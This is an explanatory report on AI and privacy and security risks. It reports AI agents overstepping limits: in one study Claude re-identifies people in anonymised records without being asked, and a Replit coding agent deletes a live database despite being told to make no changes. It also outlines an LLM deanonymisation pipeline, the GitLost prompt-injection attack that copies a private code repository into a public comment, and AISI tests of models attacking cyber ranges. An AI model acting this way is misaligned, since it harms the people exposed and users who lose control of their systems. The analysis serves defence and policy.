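2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, much as camera companies can do with photographs, and finds the accounts with the most similar lists.
3. A stronger model reads this shortlist and picks the likeliest match.
4. A model rates how plausible each match is, and the attacker keeps only those above a chosen level.

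They ran the process on three sets of data. For the first, they looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For the second, they took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large forum and smaller ones, and treated each user's posts in the two places as if from different people. For the third, they split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part separated by a year, then hid the later parts among 10,000 profiles. The table compares the recall of the full process with that of the Netflix method, which the researchers adapted to each set.

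| Test | Netflix method at 99% precision | Language models at 99% precision | Language models at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Film discussions on Reddit | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit users a year apart | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The low figures for films come mostly from users who mentioned few films. At 90% precision, the process found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

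The older method looks so weak here partly because its inventors designed it for tables of ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using the original Netflix data. They gave each method a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors added, and asked it to find that subscriber among 1,000. With eight ratings, the older method and both language models they tested succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the older method 56% to 60% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53%. On structured data, language models offer a modest improvement at best. They make a much larger difference with ordinary writing, which the older methods could barely use.

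### More candidates, more false matches

False matches become harder to avoid as the pool of candidates grows. Suppose an attacker is looking for 1,000 people who all have accounts in the pool. The attacker's software matches a person to the right account 60% of the time, but it also matches a person to an unrelated account once in every 100,000 comparisons.

| Accounts in the pool | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
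|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 10 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 6% |

The attacker can demand stronger evidence for each match, but will then miss more of the right accounts. Lermen and colleagues' process proposes at most one account per person, so its errors cannot multiply this fast. But at 90% precision, its recall on Hacker News still fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Without the model that reads the shortlist, recall fell from 47.6% to 26.6% over the same increase in candidates.

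The researchers fitted a line to the results of the full process, which puts recall in per cent at about 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*, where *N* is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line gives 45% for a million candidates, but they didn't test a pool that large. The paper reports recall at 99% precision for the full pool of 89,000 as 45.1% in one place and 33.0% in another, without explaining the difference.

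In all of these tests, everyone the attacker looked for had an account in the pool. Real attackers will often look for people who don't. Suppose a share *π* of the people the attacker looks for have an account. The attacker matches a share *T* of these people to the right account and a share *F* to the wrong one, and matches a share *G* of the people without an account to somebody else's. Precision is then *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*G*). With *T* at 50%, *F* at 2% and *G* at 1%, precision is 96% if everyone has an account, 82% if one person in ten does and 33% if one in 100 does.

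Lermen and colleagues calculated that a cautious attacker could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. Among a million people, 100 would have a match, and the attacker would have to find nine of them while naming only one wrong person. The test included 5,000 people without a match, which is far too few to measure such a low error rate, so the claim needs more evidence.

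### How much depends on the model

Lermen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with less and with more reasoning before it answered, though they did not test successive generations of models. On Hacker News, more reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% and made no real difference at 90% precision. In the film test, it doubled recall at 99% precision, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Better reasoning seems to help most when the attacker needs to make very few mistakes.

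Some of the success may come from memorisation, since the models were probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers answer that memorisation alone wouldn't explain why extra reasoning helps. They acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages may be easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so recall in real attacks could be lower. They also cite a 2024 study in which the best language models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

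### What investigators could always do by hand

Models mainly reduce the cost of identifying careless anonymous writers. A determined investigator could always do this, and Lermen and colleagues say their models use the same clues a skilled person would notice. If an investigator needs three hours per profile, 10,000 profiles take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. At $1 to $4 per profile, an agent could attempt all of them for $10,000 to $40,000.

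The objection is a good one for anyone who already had a rich or obsessive enemy, since they were never safe, but it is much weaker for the thousands of people nobody would have paid an investigator to find. Those people relied on what the Supreme Court in 1989 called "practical obscurity", and Lermen and colleagues use the same phrase for what pseudonymous writers have lost.

An investigator also has to decide to look for someone's identity, whereas a model may identify someone while doing another task. Ko and colleagues built artificial cases in which an agent received anonymised records, other material that overlapped with them, and a harmless task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although nobody had asked it to. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this linking but also made the agent worse at its assigned task.

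### Personal data for sale

Data brokers collect and resell personal information. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought browsing histories and location data from brokers who repackage information from advertising marketplaces. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court restricted how police can obtain a person's past locations from a phone company, but an agency doesn't need a warrant to buy similar records from a broker.

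The intelligence agencies examined this practice themselves. In January 2022 a panel of senior advisers sent Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, a report on commercially available information (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2022). Haines had asked for it because of the growing volume of such data, according to ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023). Her office released a partly declassified version in June 2023.

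The panel found that agencies were collecting a "significant amount" of this information for their missions, according to *ODNI Report Reveals 'Significant' Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens* (Pompilio, 2023). *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) says the agencies did not know how much they had, what types it included or what they were doing with it. Baumohl worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had requested the report's release. An agency without an inventory of its data can hardly reassess that data when a better model arrives.

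The panel also warned that agencies could cross-reference anonymised data sets to reveal individuals. It wrote, in a passage CBS News quotes, that the information covers nearly everyone, and that few Americans seem to realise this and even fewer can prevent it. The panel reached these conclusions ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they didn't depend on today's language models. Singling people out from location records doesn't require such a model. A 2013 study that Lermen and colleagues cite found that four points in space and time were enough to do so for 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

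A language model adds the ability to read different kinds of records together and write a summary of each person. ODNI (2024), writing about analytic tools in general, said data that seems harmless on its own can raise serious privacy concerns when there is more of it and the tools improve. It issued this statement in May 2024 with a framework for how intelligence agencies should handle sensitive data they buy.

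### Anthropic and the Defense Department

This combination of purchased data and AI became part of a public dispute in 2026. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

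Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that a limit based on the law was too weak because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei wrote that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Anthropic also warned in an email to the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Ko and colleagues' results from harmless tasks make that a reasonable concern.

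The Department denied wanting to do this. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In a meeting, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the Department. Publicly, he argued that the military needed Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and that a company's terms of service should not override the military's decisions.

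The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell was right that the law forbids it if the term means tapping Americans' phones without warrants. But if it also covers running a model over location records from a broker, a promise to obey the law would not rule that out, because Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) found no federal limits on what the government can do with such data. Axios also noted in early March that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit the practice.

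None of this shows that the Department planned to analyse Americans' purchased records in bulk. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought this aim "seems unlikely" given the restrictions in US law. It also quotes the surveillance researcher Matthew Guariglia, who advised people to watch "the laying of infrastructure" because its uses tend to come later. Daniels may be right about the Department's current plans, but the purchased data will still be there if those plans change.

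Anthropic's restriction was also weaker than it might seem from the argument over it, because it was only a contract term. The company could not enforce it with software or see how the Department used Claude.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The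 Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Both lawsuits concern how the government treated a supplier, so even a final victory for Anthropic would leave agencies free to buy the same data and analyse it with another company's model.

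### Why published data is hard to take back

In 2006, the internet company AOL published the search histories of hundreds of thousands of its users, with numbers in place of names. It withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it. Two decades later, Ko and colleagues chose 40 of the histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which users had plainly identified themselves. They gave these to an agent with web access, and it identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying the person behind a history also reveals who made any searches in it about illness, debt or a family crisis.

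People can replace a leaked password or repair a vulnerable server they own, but they cannot change where they worked in 2006 or what they searched for. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of re-identification by AI agents, notes that a data set that was anonymous on release can also become identifiable as other information accumulates. Whoever approves a release has to guess what people will publish later and what later models will be able to do with it.

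The people in the data usually had little say in what happened to it. AOL's users did not ask it to publish their searches, and most people whose movements a broker sells have never dealt with the broker. The scientists whom Anthropic interviewed had slightly more say, because they took part in a study that promised some redaction. People who post under a pseudonym choose to publish their words, but many wrote them years before a model could link them to a name.

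### Deletion, purchase limits and bulk access

Deletion works best before anyone else has a copy. A broker that erases location records after a month has less data to sell or expose in a breach. Deleting an old post does much less. Lermen and colleagues took the Reddit comments they used from archives on a public file-sharing service, and deleting a comment from Reddit does not remove it from those archives.

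Rewriting text before release does not reliably hide its author. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested several tools that reword people's messages to AI systems to hide who wrote them. The tools barely changed how often an attacker could link the messages to their authors.

Limits on bulk access protect data that has not yet been copied elsewhere. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, Lermen calls restricting access the most effective short-term measure and suggests that websites cap automated requests and block mass downloads. With a cap of 1,000 profiles a day per account, copying 89,000 profiles would take about three months, but an attacker with 100 accounts could do it in a day unless the site noticed that the accounts were connected. Such limits also hinder historians and researchers, and they hardly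 affect an agent that looks for one person through an ordinary search engine.

The companies that run the models could refuse to help, but each step looks like ordinary work, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list. Lermen points out that an attacker can split the job into harmless-looking pieces, or use an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

A legal limit on government purchases would be more dependable than a term in one supplier's contract, because it would apply whichever model an agency used. It would also deprive agencies of data they buy for intelligence work that may be legitimate. Congress could allow such purchases with a warrant, or only for foreign targets. But a rule for government buyers would leave the same records on sale to companies, stalkers and foreign intelligence services. The 2022 panel treated the open market in this data as a counterintelligence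 risk. A limit on what brokers may collect and sell would cover all of these buyers, but it wouldn't affect data the buyers already have.

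## Company files and accounts opened to AI assistants

Software checks whether a user has permission before it opens a company's internal files, a protection that published data lacks. Many companies set these permissions loosely years ago. This seldom mattered when only people had them, because few employees look through folders they don't need. An AI assistant with the same permissions can search all of those folders whenever someone asks it a question.

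### How an assistant gets its access

A language model produces text and cannot open a file by itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. That software needs an account to access the file. Office assistants usually use the account of the person asking. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, works this way. According to Microsoft, it shows people only data they already have permission to view. An agent that runs overnight or serves a whole department may instead use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and has its own permissions.

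The software proves its identity with an access key, a string of characters that works like a password. Somebody creates the key when they connect the assistant to a system such as the customer database, and the key may still work long after the project has ended. Each new connection also gives the model another tool, such as "search the calendar" or "issue a refund".

An agent can also inherit access that nobody meant to give it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the security company Wiz found that Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, automatically loaded configuration files from any project a developer opened. In some set-ups, this gave an agent all of the developer's access to Amazon's cloud.

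In a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 US security practitioners, cited by O'Reilly, 91% reported that at least half of their privileged access was always on, an arrangement known as standing access. Only 1% had fully introduced just-in-time access, in which a system grants a permission for one task and then withdraws it. That figure excludes organisations that had introduced just-in-time access only for their most important systems. In a report by Delinea, 74% of organisations said that software and AI agents needed standing access to keep services running. Both companies sell alternatives to standing access, so high figures help their business.

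Intruders can use forgotten keys too. In late June 2026 the security company Sysdig documented what it believes was the first ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent from start to finish. According to O'Reilly, the agent entered a server through a flaw that had had a patch available for more than a year, collected keys for AI and cloud services, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. A person had set up the operation and supplied administrator credentials from an earlier breach. Installing the patch would have stopped the agent from entering through that flaw, whichever model the attacker used.

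### Permissions that nobody used

Suppose an employee can open 200,000 company files and opens 30 new ones each working day. At 250 working days a year, opening them all would take almost 27 years. The employee also picks files that are useful for the job, so a list of planned redundancies could sit in a badly protected folder for years without the employee ever coming across it.

On Microsoft's Copilot blog, a staff member who posts as alexpozin (2024), in *From Oversharing to Optimization*, asked readers to imagine a similar case. An employee types a question about the company's structure, and Copilot's answer includes confidential details of a coming reorganisation. The post traces such exposure to five common causes:

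- A site's privacy setting lets in everyone in the organisation.
- The default sharing option is "everyone".
- The permissions on a file or folder no longer match those of the site that contains it.
- Somebody has shared a file with a built-in group called "everyone except external users".
- Files lack the sensitivity labels that would restrict access to them.

People also keep old permissions when they change jobs within a company. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that employees who move to another department may not realise they can still open their old department's files, but Copilot will use those files anyway.

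Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when they introduce Copilot. This is not a count of incidents, and the reorganisation is a hypothetical example. Although Microsoft sells some of the tools it recommends for finding over-shared files, it has little reason to exaggerate a problem that might put customers off its main AI product.

Copilot makes these files easier to find because it searches by meaning as well as by keyword. To do this, Microsoft converts the text of a company's files into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. If a user asks for the email in which a colleague praised a supplier, the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". An employee might find the redundancy plan by asking which teams are shrinking, whereas with keyword search alone they would have to guess that it was called "Project Heron". The language model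 then reads the passages and writes an answer, so the employee can learn what is in the plan without opening it.

Microsoft creates this index automatically for every Copilot customer, and administrators can't turn it off. They can exclude a site on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files, but this also removes the site from ordinary search. As Microsoft says, indexing doesn't change permissions, and Copilot still shows users only results they could already open. Indexing also doesn't make every carelessly shared file easy to find, because a link that works for the whole company adds the file only to the individual indexes of people who follow it, not to the company-wide index.

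### When the supplier replaces the model

The model behind an AI assistant can change while the assistant keeps the same accounts, keys and permissions. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, Anthropic's Claude models first reached Copilot in September 2025 and became the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026. Two months later, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot's chat. Microsoft marketing executive Jared Spataro told Fortune that a new model takes the lead at least every 60 days.

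On 4 September 2026 Microsoft added GPT-6 Astra to Copilot. OpenAI describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI trained Astra to respect security boundaries. In Copilot, Astra can use only the tools that Microsoft and its customers connect, so it may have little opportunity to use its hacking skills.

Customers may not know which model handled a particular request. In December 2025, Microsoft made "Auto" the default mode in Copilot, which lets software set how much reasoning each question gets (Microsoft, 2025). A month later, Microsoft upgraded customers' own Copilot agents to GPT-5.1. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an IT company's copy of the notice to customers, software now picks either a fast model or a more advanced one for each task.

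Developers who build their own programs can get a new model under an old name. Google Cloud offers names for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version. Microsoft lets many of its cloud customers move to each new default version automatically, move only when their current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. If they opt out, their program stops working once Microsoft retires the version it uses.

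OpenClaw is a personal agent that people can run on their own computers with a model they choose. According to OpenClaw's *Concepts and configuration*, users can switch models mid-session with a short command. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* warns that OpenClaw can read files, run commands and connect to outside services, and advises people to give it dedicated accounts instead of their main ones.

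NVIDIA's NemoClaw software runs such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. NVIDIA's *How do I switch which model an AI coding agent uses* explains that an operator can change the model with one command while the sandbox keeps running. To change which files the agent may reach, the operator has to recreate part of the sandbox. Changing permissions therefore interrupts the work and gives the operator a natural moment to think about the change, but changing the model does not.

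An AI agent's new model is sometimes less capable than the one it replaces. In March 2026 Anthropic restricted its subscribers' use of Claude in agents such as OpenClaw. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) then showed users how to move their existing agents to open-weight models, including models they could run on their own hardware.

### Whether anyone reviews permissions when the model changes

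Microsoft's notices to customers mostly concern whether an agent will still work. In March 2026, Microsoft moved customers' Copilot agents to GPT-5.2, which it said was better at using tools and completing tasks with many steps. In the notice, reproduced in itelio's *Copilot extensibility*, Microsoft advised customers to test their five to ten most important prompts or uses for accuracy, tone and formatting. It told them that existing settings would continue to apply and that it had identified no compliance considerations, but it did not suggest reviewing what the agents could access.

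When Microsoft replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 in another of its agent products, customers had a month to test the new model and could postpone the change by 30 days, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. baeke.info (2026) lists the phases of Microsoft's recommended process for replacing a model: discover, assess, adapt, validate, roll out and retire. None is a permission review. According to the same summary, a new model may use its tools in a different order without causing any visible error.

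In July 2026 Microsoft gave eligible customers 15 days to opt out of models that OpenAI runs itself, beginning with GPT-5.6 (*OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026). If they did nothing, Microsoft switched the models on. The choice was about which company would process their data. Microsoft also planned to run GPT-5.6 on its own cloud, so an administrator who opted out could still end up with the new model.

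Customers may still review permissions on their own initiative. A bank or a hospital, for example, may have its own procedure for model changes, which a supplier's notice wouldn't mention. The CyberArk and Delinea surveys measured standing access, so they don't show whether organisations review permissions when a model changes.

Reviewing all permissions for every new model would be impractical. A company with 5,000 employees has 5,000 sets of permissions, and if a better model were released every 60 days, the company would have to review them all six times a year. It could more easily remove unnecessary access once, keep a short list of agents that can spend money, delete records or send data outside the company, and check those agents when the model changes.

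Users of personal agents can also make each change of model a deliberate decision. Version 2026.8.1 of OpenClaw added an explicit setting that restricts which models an agent may use. The setting works less well if a name on the approved list always points to the supplier's newest model.

### The agencies' guidance on agents

On 30 April, the NSA (2026) announced advice on AI agents that it had published jointly with five other cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An office assistant that can read everything its user can read doesn't fit easily with that advice.

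The agencies illustrate the harm from too much privilege with an imagined organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when deploying it. Other agents come to rely on its output. An intruder then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

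The agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done. They want systems to check permission at every request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date. People should approve actions with serious consequences, and the agent should not decide which actions those are.

The agencies do not name a new model as a reason to review an agent's permissions. The closest they come is telling developers to evaluate agents under different conditions, "including changes in tool, models and resource access". They also recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access, but the reductions they describe follow failures or unexpected behaviour. An upgrade that works well may cause neither, even though the agent can now do much more with the same access.

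Checking every request doesn't solve this problem, because the check tests whether a given account may issue a given refund, and the result is the same whichever model made the request.

### Twenty tools and 6,840 sequences

Reviewers who check each permission separately can miss what an agent could do with several of them together. For example, an agent with 20 tools can use three different tools in 6,840 possible sequences (20 × 19 × 18).

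| Tools used in a row | Possible sequences | Time to review them at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 | 380 | about 32 hours |
| 3 | 6,840 | 570 hours |

An agent with 20 tools can use them in 8,000 sequences of three if it can use the same tool more than once. Adding a 21st tool adds one line to the list of permissions but 1,140 sequences of three different tools. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which a reviewer can do for one tool but not for every sequence.

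Permissions that each look reasonable can be dangerous in combination. An agent might need to read incoming messages, search internal files and post replies on a public page. With all three permissions, it can publish an internal file because a stranger sent a message asking for it. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools "in unanticipated sequences" and turn small errors into serious ones.

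The old model also had access to all 6,840 sequences, but it was less able to complete them because errors compound across steps.

Most sequences are harmless or pointless, so reviewers don't need to spend 570 hours on them. They can sort the tools by type and look for dangerous combinations. Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If five of the 20 tools bring in outside text, six read private data and four send messages out, they form 5 × 6 × 4, or 120, such sequences. Removing the four sending tools eliminates all 120. But with this shortcut, reviewers will find only dangers that somebody has already described. For example, an agent that can change prices and place orders could cost a company a lot of money without leaking any data.

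### How hostile text can redirect a trusted agent

An outsider without an account can still influence an agent that has one. A model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. Someone can therefore put an instruction in an email, a web page or a shared document and wait for an agent to read it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, it acts with the permissions of the user or company it works for. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

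Noma Security demonstrated an attack of this kind, called GitLost, on an agent working in GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code. According to O'Reilly, the agent had permission to read several code collections, some of them private. The researchers put instructions in a GitHub issue, a post that normally reports a bug or requests a change. The agent then copied the contents of a private collection into a public comment. It had permission for each action, so checking the actions separately would have found nothing wrong.

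Better models can be harder to fool. OpenClaw warns that smaller models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and recommends the strongest model of the latest generation for agents that use tools or do security-sensitive work. But when a better model does fall for an attack, it is more likely to complete the harmful task. For example, if hostile text fools an old model 20% of the time, and the model then completes the task 10% of the time, the attack succeeds in 2% of attempts. If a new model is fooled only 5% of the time but then completes the task 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in 4% of attempts. The new model would have to be fooled less than 2.5% of the time to be safer than the old one.

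### Mistakes by weaker models

Weak models can do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin said he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. A more reliable model would have been less likely to make this mistake with the same access. The separation is useful with any model, because an agent that can reach only a development database can't delete the live one.

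A company may lose some of the safety it gains from a better model by giving the model more work. If an agent deletes the wrong record once in 1,000 tasks and handles 100 tasks a day, it makes this mistake about once every ten days. If its replacement makes the mistake once in 10,000 tasks but handles 2,000 a day, it deletes the wrong record about once every five days, twice as often as before.

Greater accuracy helps most when an agent can change or delete things, but it does little about files shared too widely. If an employee asks Copilot a question and it shows them a reorganisation plan, it has answered correctly, using a file the employee had permission to open.

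## One test network attacked by successive models

When a company gives its AI assistant a new model, it often adds new tools and uses at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the model alone adds to the risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has come closest to isolating the model's effect. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for testing attack and defence, and has successive models attack the same network, with the same machines and weaknesses.

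### The corporate and industrial ranges

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. The industrial range, Cooling Tower, imitates a control system for physical equipment, and a full attack takes seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network, and the designers have left weaknesses for it to find. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the corporate attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, though an earlier paper estimated 14.

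In that paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model could use a limited number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack on the corporate network, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8.

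Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also let models complete up to 59% more steps, and required no special skill from the person running them. Opus 4.6 went from an average of 9.8 steps to about 16, at about $85 a run. Each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same number of steps. If that pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 380 times as many tokens again to average 32 steps, which would cost more than $30,000 a run. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker model by spending more, but waiting for a better one would usually be far cheaper.

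On the industrial range, the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. The operator of a factory or power station might have concluded from those figures that there was plenty of time to prepare.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. It did not complete the industrial range because it got stuck on the range's ordinary office IT, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The failure therefore showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

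A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. No model had completed the industrial range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts.

The newer version was still called Mythos Preview, so an owner who watches only for new model names could miss an improvement like this. But ten attempts are too few to measure the size of the improvement. If two models each had a 45% chance of completing the corporate range and made ten attempts, their numbers of completions would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

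### Comparison with the 32-step calculation

Results from the ranges provide a check on the earlier 32-step calculation. With a chance *p* of success at each step and no retries, a model completes *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*) steps on average. Each average AISI measured therefore corresponds to a value of *p*, and *p*³² is the share of attempts that should complete all 32 steps.

| Model and token budget | Average steps | Matching value of *p* | Predicted complete attacks | Actual complete attacks |
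|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | 0.630 | almost none | none |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | 0.912 | 5% | none |
| Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 0.953 | 21% | none |
| Mythos Preview (April), 100 million | 22 | 0.976 | 46% | 30% |

The calculation matches the general pattern of the results. The average number of steps completed rose for a year and a half without a single complete attack, and then one new model completed three. A count of complete attacks alone would have shown no progress until April 2026.

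It also predicts too many complete attacks. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about two of its ten long runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none. The most likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others, so many runs stop at the same place. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a missing skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan.

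The values of *p* are only a way of comparing averages, because the real ranges let a model retry after mistakes until its tokens run out. Nobody on the network reacts to its failures.

### Zero Energy, a network without a planted route

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for a model to find.

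AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) compares three OpenAI models on this network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the time and cost of a typical success.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
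| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of $168 would pay for less than three hours of a professional's work at the university experiment's rate of $60 an hour. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78%, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

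OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was in Microsoft's Copilot by early September. A company with a similar network could have tested it against OpenAI's best model in August, seen every attack fail, and still been vulnerable to Astra a month later. But Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so the true difference between the models may be smaller than it appears in the table.

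Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI ran it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold, so the result is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

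*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits of the test. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. It isn't clear whether its size made the attack easier or harder, because a small network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in.

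AISI regards the result as a minimum, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human giving it directions could improve its performance. The NCSC responded to the test with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Alarms and the price of being caught

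None of the three ranges had anyone defending it. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system investigated its warnings. On The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real companies vary widely in how well they detect intruders, and some would not notice one for months.

Even an inattentive security team can make a large difference. If an attack sets off 20 alarms and the team has a 5% chance of acting on each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed 36% of the time. That falls to 12% if the chance is 10%, and to less than 1% if the chance stays at 5% but the attack sets off 100 alarms. The owner's protection therefore depends heavily on how many alarms the model sets off.

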